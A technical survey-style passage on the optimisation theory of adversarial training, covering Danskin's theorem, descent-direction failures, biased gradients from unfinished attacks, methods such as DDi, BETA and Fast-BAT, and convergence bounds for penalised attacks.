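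The uniform draw is easy to arrange, but exact maximization is not. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to projected gradient attacks, although training on them works well in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats adversarial training as an approximation, and notes that one failed attack is not evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues partly defend attacks that stop at a local maximum, arguing that such a point is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so its gradient is informative about the worst-case loss over that set. But the set can differ from one update to the next, so this doesn't make the gradient unbiased for φ.

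The uniqueness condition can be weakened to require only that all the maximisers have the same weight gradient, as Sabelli (2026) notes when stating the theorem in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*. This weaker condition holds at almost every w. Under Danskin's conditions, φᵢ is locally Lipschitz and therefore differentiable almost everywhere. Where φᵢ is differentiable, its slopes along d and −d are negatives of each other, which is possible for every d only if all the maximisers have the same weight gradient.

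This argument is incomplete because training doesn't visit weights at random. Training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation until another perturbation becomes equally bad, so it tends to move the weights towards ties.

### Why one worst attack may not give a descent direction

Mądry and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem. Their corollary states that if the attack finds any maximiser and the weight gradient there is not zero, then the negative of that gradient is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, showing that a step in that direction can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

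The proof mistakenly checks the slope of the worst-case loss along +g instead of −g, where g is the weight gradient at the chosen maximiser. Danskin's formula with d = g gives a slope of at least g · g, which is positive, so the loss rises along +g. If the loss were differentiable, it would therefore fall along −g, but at a kink the slope in one direction does not determine the slope in the other. The slope along −g is the largest value of −g · g′ over the gradients g′ of all the maximisers, and it is positive if any g′ points more than 90 degrees away from g.

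Cevher's (2023) lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* illustrates this with the loss wδ. At w = 0, every δ between −1 and 1 is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step in the direction −1 raises the worst-case loss |w|. This refutes the corollary, but w = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have lowered the worst-case loss. The failure is more troubling when a descent direction exists but the attack's gradient does not give one.

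Suppose that at w = (0, 0) two perturbations A and B are tied as the worst, with losses

A: 1 + w₁, B: 1 − 2w₁ + w₂.

The gradients of A's and B's losses are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). If the attack returns A, a step of size t along −(1, 0) lowers A's loss to 1 − t but raises B's to 1 + 2t, so the worst-case loss rises. If it returns B, a step of size t along (2, −1) raises A's loss to 1 + 2t. A step of size t against the average of the two gradients, (−0.5, 0.5), also raises the worst-case loss, because it raises A's loss by 0.5t.

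Some unequal averages do give a descent direction. Putting weight a on A's gradient and 1 − a on B's gives (3a − 2, 1 − a). This vector is shortest at a = 0.7, where it equals (0.1, 0.3). A step of t along −(0.1, 0.3) lowers both losses by 0.1t. In this example, the weighted average gives a descent direction only if a is between 2/3 and 5/7.

In general, the shortest vector v in the convex hull of the gradients (the set of all their weighted averages) gives a direction that works. For every g in the hull, v · g is at least v · v, so when v is nonzero, a small step along −v lowers the loss at every tied perturbation. If v is zero, no direction lowers all of these losses, and the weights are already at a stationary point.

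### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues turn this into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lists the steps. DDi attacks the batch M times from different starting points and computes one weight gradient for each set of attacks. It then finds the shortest weighted average of these M gradients, rescales it to length 1 and steps against it. The attacks take M times as much computation as attacking the batch once. The true set of maximisers may be infinite, so M attacks can only approximate it.

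On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that their method increased robustness faster early in training than ordinary projected gradient attacks did, and that training was more stable. These networks are covered by the theory because they had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training on projected gradient attacks still performs better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are more common in practice, and that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher says in a lecture that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter".

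The example with A and B suggests one reason it might not. Suppose the trainer repeatedly steps by 0.1 times the gradient at whichever perturbation is currently worse, and picks A in a tie. The first step raises the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.2. B is now the worse perturbation, so the second step uses its gradient. After ten steps, seven with A's gradient and three with B's, the model's weights are (−0.1, −0.3) and the worst-case loss is 0.9. Ten steps of size 0.1 along the shortest vector end at the same point. Using a single attack at each step thus reproduces the weights 0.7 and 0.3 on the two gradients over time, although the loss rises and falls along the way.

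This depends on an attack that finds which perturbation is currently worse. If the attack chose A or B at random with equal probability, the average step would raise A's loss by 0.05 each time, and the worst-case loss would keep growing. This problem can still occur when different peaks have similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues found, because their weight gradients can be very different. The example is also convex, so a small enough step against any subgradient brings the weights closer to the solution even if the loss rises. This is not guaranteed for neural networks.

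The rescaling step in DDi may also make models look more robust than they are. Raina and colleagues applied DDi to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Under an attack that substitutes words, its accuracy was 61.07%, compared with 20.42% after ordinary training and 26.70% after training on projected gradient attacks. However, ordinary training with the same rescaling, without any attacks during training, reached 53.03%. The rescaling had made the models almost completely confident in every answer, which left the attack with hardly any signal to follow. When Raina and colleagues recalibrated the models' confidence, most of the apparent robustness disappeared. They tested only text classifiers, so the CIFAR-10 gains may have a different cause.

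### Linear models, where the attack is exact

Linear models remove the doubt about the attack. Take a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and the logistic loss, and let the attacker shift each coordinate of x by up to ε. The loss falls as y w·x rises, so the worst attack shifts coordinate j by −εy·sign(wⱼ). The worst-case loss on one example is therefore

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A single step of the fast gradient sign method finds this attack exactly. If no weight is zero the maximiser is unique, so a uniformly drawn example gives an unbiased estimate of ∇φ.

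The worst-case loss has a kink where a weight is zero. At that point, the attacker's shift in that coordinate does not change the loss, but it does change the weight gradient. Every example has this kink in the same place, so averaging over the data does not smooth it out.

Near such a kink, a gradient step can raise the worst-case loss even when the gradient is exact. Suppose the only example is x = (1, 0.1) with label +1, ε = 0.6, and the weights are (1, 0.01). The worst attack changes the input to (0.4, −0.5), and the worst-case loss is 0.515. A gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to about (1.16, −0.19). The second weight is now negative, so the worst attack changes the input to (0.4, 0.7) instead, and the worst-case loss is 0.541. The loss rose because the step crossed the kink, and a sufficiently small step would have lowered it.

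Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study gradient descent on this loss with any constant step size. They assume that some linear classifier separates the two classes even under the worst attack. The direction of the weights then converges to the one with the largest margin after the attack, but very slowly. The error after t steps is of order log log t / log t, and they give a dataset on which it shrinks no faster. For a fixed dataset, the loss falls roughly as 1/t. Yet for every attack size and every number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above a constant after that many steps, where the constant depends only on the attack size, and on which the loss rises infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss eventually falls at every step. Feng and Paudice use the full dataset and exact attacks, so neither sampling noise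 nor a weak attack explains these difficulties.

Sabelli adds random sampling. Each update draws a new example from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions and applies the exact worst perturbation within a Euclidean ball of radius ε. In high dimensions, the random learning curve concentrates around a deterministic one, which Sabelli computes from a system of differential equations.

For least squares with a single class and no label noise, some constant learning rates guarantee steady progress towards the solution when there is no attacker, but none does when there is one. The form of the loss suggests why. If the model's error on an example is r, the attacker can increase its size by up to ε‖w‖, so the worst-case loss is proportional to (|r| + ε‖w‖)². Without an attacker, every r is zero at the solution, so every example's gradient vanishes there and so does the sampling noise. Under attack,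 the individual gradients are still unbiased, but they generally do not vanish at the minimiser of the average loss. Their variance therefore persists, and a constant step size keeps adding noise to the weights.

Kinks matter less in this problem. An example with r = 0 has two worst perturbations, but such examples have probability zero under Gaussian data, so the average loss is smooth except at w = 0, where Danskin's theorem gives no gradient. Sabelli therefore requires a nonzero starting point and follows the algorithm only until the theorem first fails to apply.

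### Refitting completely against each attack

The derivation of an unbiased gradient justifies only one small step per attack. If the trainer keeps fitting the model to the same perturbed inputs, those inputs soon stop being the worst ones. In the extreme case, the trainer and the attacker alternate best responses. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* proves that this procedure can fail to converge even for a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features, although the same game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium, which is robust.

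A two-feature game shows how such a cycle can arise. Every example has x = (y, 0.1y), so both features indicate the label, but the second only weakly. The attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.2, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. The loss is any decreasing function of the margin y w·x.

- At w = (1, 1), the best attack changes the features to (0.8y, −0.1y).
- The second feature now indicates the wrong label, so the trainer's best response is w = (1, −1).
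- The attacker reverses the second shift, which gives (0.8y, 0.3y).
- The trainer's best response is w = (1, 1), and the cycle starts again.

The worst-case margin is 0.7 at w = (1, 1) and 0.5 at w = (1, −1). The best weights are w = (1, 0), which ignore the weak feature and have a worst-case margin of 0.8, but the players never reach them. These weights are part of the game's only equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts the second feature by exactly −0.1y and so makes it useless. Both players here solve their own problems exactly, so better attacks would not help. Smaller weight updates would help, because the gradient at each new attack pushes the second weight back towards zero.

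*AT-Field* (2026) attributes a different kind of cycling to interactions between training examples. It proves that examples in different batches can form a game without a potential, where no single function decreases as all of them make progress. It also proves that gradient descent can cycle in such a game. With exact attacks and unique maximisers, the average update has the potential φ, so cycles of this kind must come from imperfect attacks, ties, or steps large enough for the order of the batches to matter.

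### Maximising the loss is not maximising the error

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) dispute the assumption, made so far, that the worst-case loss is the right quantity to minimise. Users care about the error rate, the fraction of answers that are wrong. Because the error rate has no useful gradient, trainers replace it with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This substitution is sound for the trainer, since cross-entropy (suitably scaled) is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error too. But the attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error rises.

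Cevher gives an example with four classes in which the correct answer is "dog". One perturbation gives probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so the model makes a mistake. Another gives 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the others, so the model is still correct. The cross-entropy is 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the second perturbation, even though only the first causes an error.

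Robey and colleagues propose an attack called BETA ("best targeted attack"), which maximises the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's score. The attacker maximises this margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the model misclassifies the perturbed input. The trainer then minimises cross-entropy at that perturbation. With only two classes, the attack is equivalent to maximising cross-entropy, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin.

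With more classes, the two players optimise different functions, and Danskin's theorem no longer justifies the weight update. The perturbation maximises the margin rather than the cross-entropy, so its movement as the weights change can alter the cross-entropy to first order. Holding the perturbation fixed while computing the gradient omits this effect, so the gradient may be biased for the new objective even if the attack is exact. The omitted term is zero if the best perturbation stays at the same corner of the allowed set when the weights change slightly.

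Cevher's lecture lists CIFAR-10 results for both approaches. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the best point in training and at the end. APGD is a projected gradient attack that adjusts its own step size.

| Training attack | Clean, best | 10-step attack, best | 10-step attack, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, 10 steps | 83.71 | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
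| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

With ten steps, BETA did not raise the best accuracy under either attack, but its accuracy hardly declined later in training. Over the same period, the network trained on ordinary projected gradient attacks lost almost seven points under the 10-step attack and less than two under APGD. BETA also needs a separate attack for each wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10, so trainers who can stop when accuracy peaks have less to gain from it.

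## What an unfinished attack does to the weight update

A projected gradient attack usually stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has reached a maximum. If it has not, the weight gradient is generally a biased estimate of the gradient of the worst-case loss φ. The size of the error depends on how far the attack fell short. The trainer cannot determine this shortfall from the loss alone, because the maximum loss differs from image to image and is unknown.

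### Measuring how finished an attack is

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a measure that they call the first-order stationary condition. Let g be the gradient of one example's loss with respect to its perturbation, taken at the current δ. The measure is

c(δ) = the maximum of (δ′ − δ) · g over all δ′ in S.

This is the largest rise in loss that the current gradient predicts for any move within the allowed set. It is never negative, because choosing δ′ = δ gives zero.

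When S lets each coordinate vary between −ε and ε, the maximum has a simple formula. The product δ′ · g is largest when every δ′ⱼ equals ε·sign(gⱼ), so that coordinate j contributes ε|gⱼ|. Therefore

c(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − δ · g = Σⱼ |gⱼ| (ε − δⱼ sign(gⱼ)).

For example, if ε = 0.1, g = (3, −1) and δ = (0.1, 0.05), the first coordinate is already at the limit the gradient pushes it towards, so it adds nothing. The second adds 1 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.15, the predicted gain from moving it to −0.1.

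No term in the sum can be negative, so c is zero only if every term is zero. Each coordinate then either has zero gradient or sits at the limit towards which its gradient points. If the loss is concave in δ, it never rises above its tangents, so c is an upper bound on how far the loss is below its maximum. In that case, c = 0 proves that the attack has found a maximum.

Without concavity, c = 0 proves much less. Liang and colleagues give the example of a one-layer ReLU network with loss max(wδ, 0)², where δ is between −1 and 1. At w = 1 and δ = 0, the gradient in δ is zero, so c = 0, but the loss is at its minimum. The weight gradient is also zero there, while the gradient of the worst-case loss, w², is 2.

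### Experiments with stronger and weaker attacks

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and an eight-layer network. They sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by c and found that accuracy was lower and loss higher in groups with lower c, in a nearly linear relation. They also followed 20 attacks step by step. c fell consistently towards zero while the losses levelled off at very different values, so c is easier to compare across images than the loss.

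They then trained networks with 20-step attacks of different step sizes. Steps of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and steps of ε/8 gave the least robust. In the more robust networks, the last epoch's attacks had values of c closer to zero, although the losses had almost the same distribution. Changing the number of steps from 10 to 40, at a step size of ε/6, made little difference. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the allowed range from one side to the other.

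The timing of strong attacks mattered more. Values of c were lowest at epoch 10 of 120, so attacks on a partly trained network are easy to finish. But the final network was more robust when Wang and colleagues used single steps of size ε for the first 20 epochs. The share of late attacks with c below 0.1 also rose, from under 30% to above 35%.

This led them to a dynamic schedule that stops each example's attack once c falls below a threshold, or after ten steps. On CIFAR-10 the threshold starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero by epoch 100. The table gives accuracy in per cent. C&W is a 30-step attack on the margin between class scores. The figures for standard training of the wide network match those of Mądry and colleagues.

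| Network | Training | Clean | One-step attack | 20-step attack | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | Standard | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight-layer | Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide | Standard | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide | Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

The dynamic schedule raises accuracy by two to three points under the 20-step attack but by less than one point under C&W. Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) got less favourable results when they reran it in *Amata*, training a residual network for 100 epochs. The schedule raised accuracy under a 20-step attack only from 47.31% to 47.75%, lowered accuracy under C&W from 51.73% to 47.70%, and took 13% longer than standard training.

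Amata itself is a simpler schedule, meant to save time. It does not use c, and it increases the number of attack steps linearly over training, here from 2 to 10, while shrinking the steps so that the total distance stays at 20/255. In the same comparison it scored 47.62% under the 20-step attack and 52.94% under C&W, and training took 62% as long as standard training. The average attack has six steps, so each weight update needs about seven gradients instead of eleven, or 64% as many, which is close to the measured time.

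Ye and colleagues justify the increase with a one-dimensional example. In it, the loss curves more sharply in the perturbation as the weight approaches its solution, so coarse attacks are good enough at first but not later. They also plotted the loss around an image during real training and saw it become steeper.

A fixed number of steps also doesn't suit every image, because some attacks need far more steps than others. Liang and colleagues ran two standard evaluation attacks for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The number of steps an attack took to find its best value varied widely between images, and the default limits mostly stopped the attacks too early.

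### From a shortfall in loss to a biased gradient

Under strong concavity, we can turn a shortfall in the attacker's loss into a bound on the error in the weight gradient. Fix the weights and suppose that the loss ℓ on one example has curvature at least μ in the perturbation, with its maximum at δ*. Strong concavity means that

ℓ(δ) ≤ ℓ(δ*) + ∇ℓ(δ*) · (δ − δ*) − (μ/2)‖δ − δ*‖².

The middle term is zero or negative, because no allowed move away from the maximum can have a positive slope. If the attack comes within e of the maximum loss, it follows that (μ/2)‖δ − δ*‖² ≤ e, or

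‖δ − δ*‖ ≤ √(2e/μ).

Suppose the weight gradient changes by at most L per unit change in the perturbation. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at δ* is the gradient of the worst-case loss, so the gradient at δ differs from it by at most L√(2e/μ).

With L = 2, μ = 1 and e = 0.01, the attack lies within 0.14 of the maximiser and the weight gradient is off by at most 0.28. A small shortfall in loss can therefore cause a much larger error in the gradient. Because of the square root, the shortfall has to shrink 100-fold to reduce the bound tenfold. When the inner problem is strongly concave, plain gradient ascent with a suitable step size multiplies the distance to the maximiser by at most 1 − 1/κ per step, so about 2.3κ further steps are enough for the tenfold reduction.

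The bound holds with equality in Boţ and Böhm's game, where μ = L = 1. The shortfall is e = (y − x)²/2, and the error in the trainer's gradient has size |y − x| = √(2e).

Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound using c instead of e. The trainer can compute c but not e. The distance to the maximiser is at most √(c/μ), and the weight gradient is off by at most L√(c/μ).

### How the bias becomes a floor

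Their convergence theorem carries this error through a whole training run. Let L bound all the rates at which the gradients change. Let σ² bound the sampling variance, and let Δ be the initial value of φ minus its minimum. If every attack ends with a stationarity value of at most c, and the step size suits the length of the run, then the squared gradient of φ, averaged over T updates, is at most

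4σ√(MΔ/T) + 2L²c/μ, where M = L + L²/μ.

The first term vanishes as T grows, but the second does not. The proof shows why. With step size a, one update lowers φ on average by at least

(a/2)‖∇φ‖² − aL²c/μ − Ma²σ².

Reducing the step size a makes the noise term negligible, since that term scales with a². But the bias term and the expected progress both scale with a, so smaller steps shrink them by the same factor. Once ‖∇φ‖² falls below 2L²c/μ, the theorem no longer guarantees any progress. For L = 2, μ = 1 and c = 0.01, this bias floor is 0.08, which corresponds to a gradient norm of about 0.28.

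Averaging over more data reduces σ² but not the floor, which comes from bias. Errors on different examples may partly cancel, but a larger batch does not remove the remaining bias.

Boţ and Böhm's game can produce such a floor even without sampling noise. In this example, the attack restarts from y = 0 before each weight update, takes ascent steps of 0.5, and stops once it is within 0.2 of the worst perturbation, so e is at most 0.02. The trainer starts at x = 1 and also uses steps of 0.5. After six updates, x is 0.387. One ascent step then brings y to 0.193, which is close enough for the attack to stop. Training stalls there because the trainer's gradient, −x/2 + y, is exactly zero. The gradient of φ is 0.19, so the trainer's gradient is off by 0.19, within the 0.2 that the bound allows.

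If the attack always takes two steps instead, the perturbation is 0.75x and the trainer's gradient is x/4, which has the right sign but is half the correct value. The error shrinks along with x, so training is slower but x still converges to 0.

General results on biased gradients make the same distinction. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) shows that a bias that does not shrink with the gradient confines stochastic gradient descent to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, which it reaches in a finite number of steps. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) has a similar error floor in its general theorem. It also proves convergence without a floor for some biased estimates, provided that the inner product of the average estimate with the true gradient is at least the true gradient's squared length. The two-step attack meets this condition if we double its gradient,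 which is equivalent to doubling the trainer's step size.

### Where the argument breaks down

Strong concavity is a doubtful assumption for neural networks. A strongly concave loss has only one maximiser in the allowed set, but Mądry and colleagues found many distant perturbations with similar losses. A ReLU network is also linear in its input within each small region, and the cross-entropy of linear scores is convex, so μ cannot be positive there. As μ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit and stops usefully limiting the bias.

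The bias can still be small, because a loss that is convex in the perturbation often has its maximum at a corner of the allowed set, and signed steps can reach a corner exactly. For a linear classifier, k signed steps of size s, starting from zero, find the exact worst perturbation of size ks. If the attack stops early, so that ks is less than ε, the weight gradient is biased for the intended worst-case loss but unbiased for the worst-case loss of an attacker limited to perturbations of size ks.

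The theory explains why weak early attacks might be harmless, but not why they improved the final network. The proof also works with a threshold that changes during training, in which case the average threshold replaces c, so weak attacks at the start need not raise the floor for later updates. However, the theorem concerns the gradient of the training objective, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new images. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples may interfere with feature learning if they come too early, but they leave the interaction between early and late training as an open problem.

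### Treating the attack as part of the model

If the trainer knows that the attack will stop after T steps, the trainer can minimise the loss that this attack produces. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, develop this approach. Let A(w, z) be the perturbation that the attack returns, where the random seed z fixes its starting point and any sampling. The new objective is the attacked loss,

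h(w) = the average of f(w, A(w, z)) over z.

It is never greater than φ(w), since no attack can exceed the maximum. Its gradient has two parts, because changing the weights also changes what the attack returns:

∇h(w) = the average of ∇_w f + (∂A/∂w)ᵀ ∇_δ f, with both gradients at δ = A(w, z).

Standard adversarial training uses only the first part, the partial gradient. Computing the total gradient, which is the sum of the two parts, requires backpropagating through every step of the attack. When the seed is drawn at random, the total gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇h, regardless of how short the attack is or what shape the inner problem has.

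To calculate the difference in Boţ and Böhm's game, suppose again that the attack starts from y = 0 and takes K steps of size 0.5. It returns y = (1 − r)x, where r = 1/2ᴷ. The partial gradient is then (1/2 − r)x and the total gradient is (1/2 − r²)x, while the gradient of φ is x/2.

| Attack steps | Perturbation | Partial gradient | Total gradient | Gradient of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5x | 0 | 0.25x | 0.5x |
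| 2 | 0.75x | 0.25x | 0.438x | 0.5x |
| 3 | 0.875x | 0.375x | 0.484x | 0.5x |

With one attack step, the partial gradient does not move x, while the total gradient moves it towards the solution. In this game the total gradient is also closer to the gradient of φ, because its error is proportional to r² instead of r. This is not guaranteed when the inner problem has several peaks, because the attack may climb the wrong one.

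Fiez and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on h reaches an approximately stationary point, and that the number of updates needed grows as the fourth power of the required precision. The theorem also covers an attacker who runs several attacks and keeps the best result. It does not assume concavity, but it requires the attack's output to change smoothly with the weights.

How smoothly the attack's output changes with the weights depends on the inner problem. For T ascent steps of size b, the output changes by at most (1 + bL)ᵀ times the change in the weights. The factor is bLT if the inner problem is concave, and κ for any T if it is strongly concave. With bL = 0.5 and T = 10, the general factor is 58 and the concave factor is 5. On MNIST, the measured gradients did not grow exponentially with T.

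The theorem does not cover the usual attacks because they use projection, which violates its smoothness requirement. In their MNIST experiment, Fiez and colleagues used ten steps of gradient ascent without projection. Training with the total gradient gave more robust networks than training with the partial gradient, both against attacks like the one used in training and against attacks with other settings. But without projection, the size of the perturbation had no fixed limit ε, so these results are not comparable with the usual accuracy figures.

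### Signed steps and Fast-BAT

The usual attacks also take the sign of the gradient. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, point out that the sign function has zero derivative almost everywhere. If the starting point doesn't depend on the weights, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves a signed attack's perturbation exactly the same. The second part of the total gradient is then zero, and the ordinary weight gradient is the exact gradient of the attacked loss h at almost every w.

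However, h can jump where a sign changes, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. Suppose the loss is wδ + δ³ and the attack takes one signed step of size 1 from δ = 0. The attack returns −1 when w is negative and 1 when w is positive. If w starts negative, descent raises it towards zero, and the attacked loss falls towards −1. When a descent step then takes w just past zero, the loss jumps to just above 1.

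Zhang and colleagues' own method, Fast-BAT, does not take the sign of the gradient. It treats training as a bilevel problem, in which the attacker solves a lower-level problem and the trainer minimises the loss at its solution. The lower-level problem replaces the attacker's loss with a linear approximation around a point z and adds the penalty (λ/2)‖δ − z‖². The solution is one ordinary gradient step of size 1/λ from z, followed by projection. An earlier unsigned step produces z.

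The weight update then includes a correction for how this solution moves as the weights change. Coordinates at the edge of the allowed set stay there when the weights change slightly, so only the other coordinates contribute. To simplify the correction, the method sets the second derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the perturbation to zero, which is plausible for ReLU networks. Computing that derivative instead raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 48.83% to 49.13% and made each epoch about a third longer. This result is further evidence against a large μ.

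When both players use the same loss, the correction vanishes if the attack is exact, because each coordinate then either stays at its limit or has no gradient. The same condition makes c zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that limits on the perturbation generally keep the correction from vanishing, even with a shared loss, but Fast-BAT needs the correction because its attack solves only an approximate problem.

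The full correction would make the update a gradient of the bilevel objective, apart from the error in approximating the second derivative. In practice, Fast-BAT gives the correction about one hundredth of its full weight or less, so the update is biased for that objective and generally also for φ. The convergence analysis allows only a bias that disappears when the batch contains the whole dataset, so it does not cover the reduced weight, which introduces the same error at every batch size.

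The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, using the same ε in training and testing.

| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Attacked, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Attacked, ε = 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 82.39 | 45.49 | 44.15 | 21.83 | 7.7 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 | 48.83 | 68.16 | 27.69 | 20.5 |
| Seven signed steps | 81.43 | 50.63 | 61.55 | 31.11 | 121.5 |

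Fast-BAT closes more than half of the gap between one-step and seven-step training in about a sixth of the time seven-step training takes. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the correction, because Fast-BAT also replaces one signed step with two unsigned ones. The longer attack does not fully explain the improvement, since training with two signed steps reached only 44.62% at ε = 8/255.

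## Penalised attacks: convergence proofs and a comparison on images

The bounds for unfinished attacks need a strongly concave inner problem, which neural networks generally don't provide. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, create one by letting the attacker move an input any distance, with a penalty for the distance moved. In this penalised form, adversarial training with a smooth network can meet the conditions of several convergence proofs for SGDA and related methods.

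### A price in place of a limit

For each example, the attacker now maximises

ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) − γ‖δᵢ‖²,

where γ is the price of squared distance. The joint loss f(w, δ) is the average of these penalised losses, and φ(w) is its maximum over δ. Boţ and Böhm describe where the penalty comes from. In the original problem, the attacker replaces the whole data distribution with another one within a Wasserstein distance ρ, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A Lagrange multiplier turns this limit into a price.

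On a finite dataset, let δ* be the best penalised attack and ρ its average squared length. No attack with an average squared length of at most ρ causes a higher loss than δ*. Such an attack would have a penalty no larger than that of δ*, so it would beat δ* in the penalised problem. The whole dataset shares the budget ρ, so the attacker can use most of it on a few vulnerable images. Accuracy under a penalised attack is therefore not comparable with accuracy under a fixed limit per pixel.

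A large penalty coefficient γ makes the inner problem strongly concave because the penalty curves downwards by 2γ in every direction. If the loss curves upwards in the input by at most C, the penalised loss curves downwards by at least μ = 2γ − C. But a large γ also weakens the attack. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input equals 2γδ, so the length of the perturbation δ is that gradient's length divided by 2γ.

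For a logistic classifier with a single weight w = 2 and an input x = 0.5 with label +1, the loss log(1 + exp(−w(x + δ))) has curvature of at most w²/4 = 1 in δ, so any γ above 0.5 makes the attacker's problem strongly concave. At γ = 1, the best perturbation is −0.5, which moves the input onto the decision boundary. At γ = 4, it is only −0.075. The larger penalty makes the attacker's problem easier, since its curvature varies between 7 and 8 instead of between 1 and 2, but the model trains against a much weaker attack.

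In the same example, how large γ must be depends on the weights. The condition is γ > w²/8, so γ = 1 is no longer enough once w exceeds about 2.8. A theorem that assumes strong concavity needs it to hold for all the weights the theorem covers, and the penalty does not keep the weights small.

ReLU networks cause a different difficulty. The function max(wδ, 0) has a kink at δ = 0 where its slope jumps upwards, and subtracting γδ² cannot make it concave there, however large γ is. The image experiments of Lin and colleagues therefore use smooth ELU activations.

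### What Lin and colleagues prove

This section has no pixel limit, so ε denotes the accuracy of the solution, as in the convergence papers. The proofs guarantee an ε-stationary point, where ‖∇φ(w)‖ ≤ ε, rather than a global minimum, because φ is generally not convex in the weights.

Lin and colleagues assume that the joint loss has gradients that change at a rate of at most L, that it is strongly concave in δ with constant μ, and that δ lies in a bounded convex set of diameter D. The stochastic gradients must be unbiased for f, with variance at most σ². As before, κ = L/μ and Δ is the initial value of φ minus its minimum. For simultaneous SGDA, the journal version of their theorem sets

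- the perturbation step b = 1/L,
- the weight step a = 1/(16(κ + 1)²L), and
- the batch size M = 48κσ²/ε², or 1 if that is larger.

The number of updates is then at most a constant times (κ²LΔ + κL²D²)/ε². With exact gradients, the method needs on the order of κ²/ε² gradient evaluations. With stochastic gradients, multiplying this number by the batch size gives a total on the order of κ³/ε⁴.

For κ = 10, these settings require perturbation steps 1,936 times as large as weight steps. If σ = 1 and ε = 0.1 too, each batch needs 48,000 examples, nearly the whole CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000. Halving ε multiplies the total number of gradients by 16.

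The guarantee is also weaker than convergence in the usual sense. The algorithm returns an iterate drawn at random from the run, and the last iterate may be worse. The theorem covers only the weights, and the perturbation may still be changing a lot when the weights are almost stationary. The result is therefore compatible with the divergence of simultaneous updates in simple games.

The table gives gradient counts under strong concavity, up to constant factors. SGDmax runs each attack until the loss is within e of its maximum. Its figures come from Sebbouh and colleagues, who credit them to Lin and colleagues.

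| Method | Exact gradients | Stochastic gradients, large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous (SGDA) | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ |
| One-step alternating | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ |
| SGDmax | κ²/ε² · log(1/e) | κ³/ε⁴ · log(1/e) |
| Randomised loop length | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ |

Running the attack almost to completion changes these bounds by at most a logarithmic factor. With exact gradients, there are better methods than any in the table. Lin and colleagues do not claim that SGDA is optimal, and they note that more elaborate methods with inner loops need only about √κ/ε² gradients, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms, while a smoothed single-loop method needs κ/ε². They also cite a local analysis in which a step-size ratio of order κ, rather than κ², is necessary and sufficient for convergence near a solution.

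### Following the perturbation through the proof

The proof tracks d, the squared distance between the current perturbation and δ*(w), the best perturbation for the current weights w. For the proof to hold, d has to be small only on average.

If the weights move by s, the attacker's gradient changes by at most Ls. Since the curvature is at least μ, the best perturbation moves by at most Ls/μ = κs, or κ times as far as the weights.

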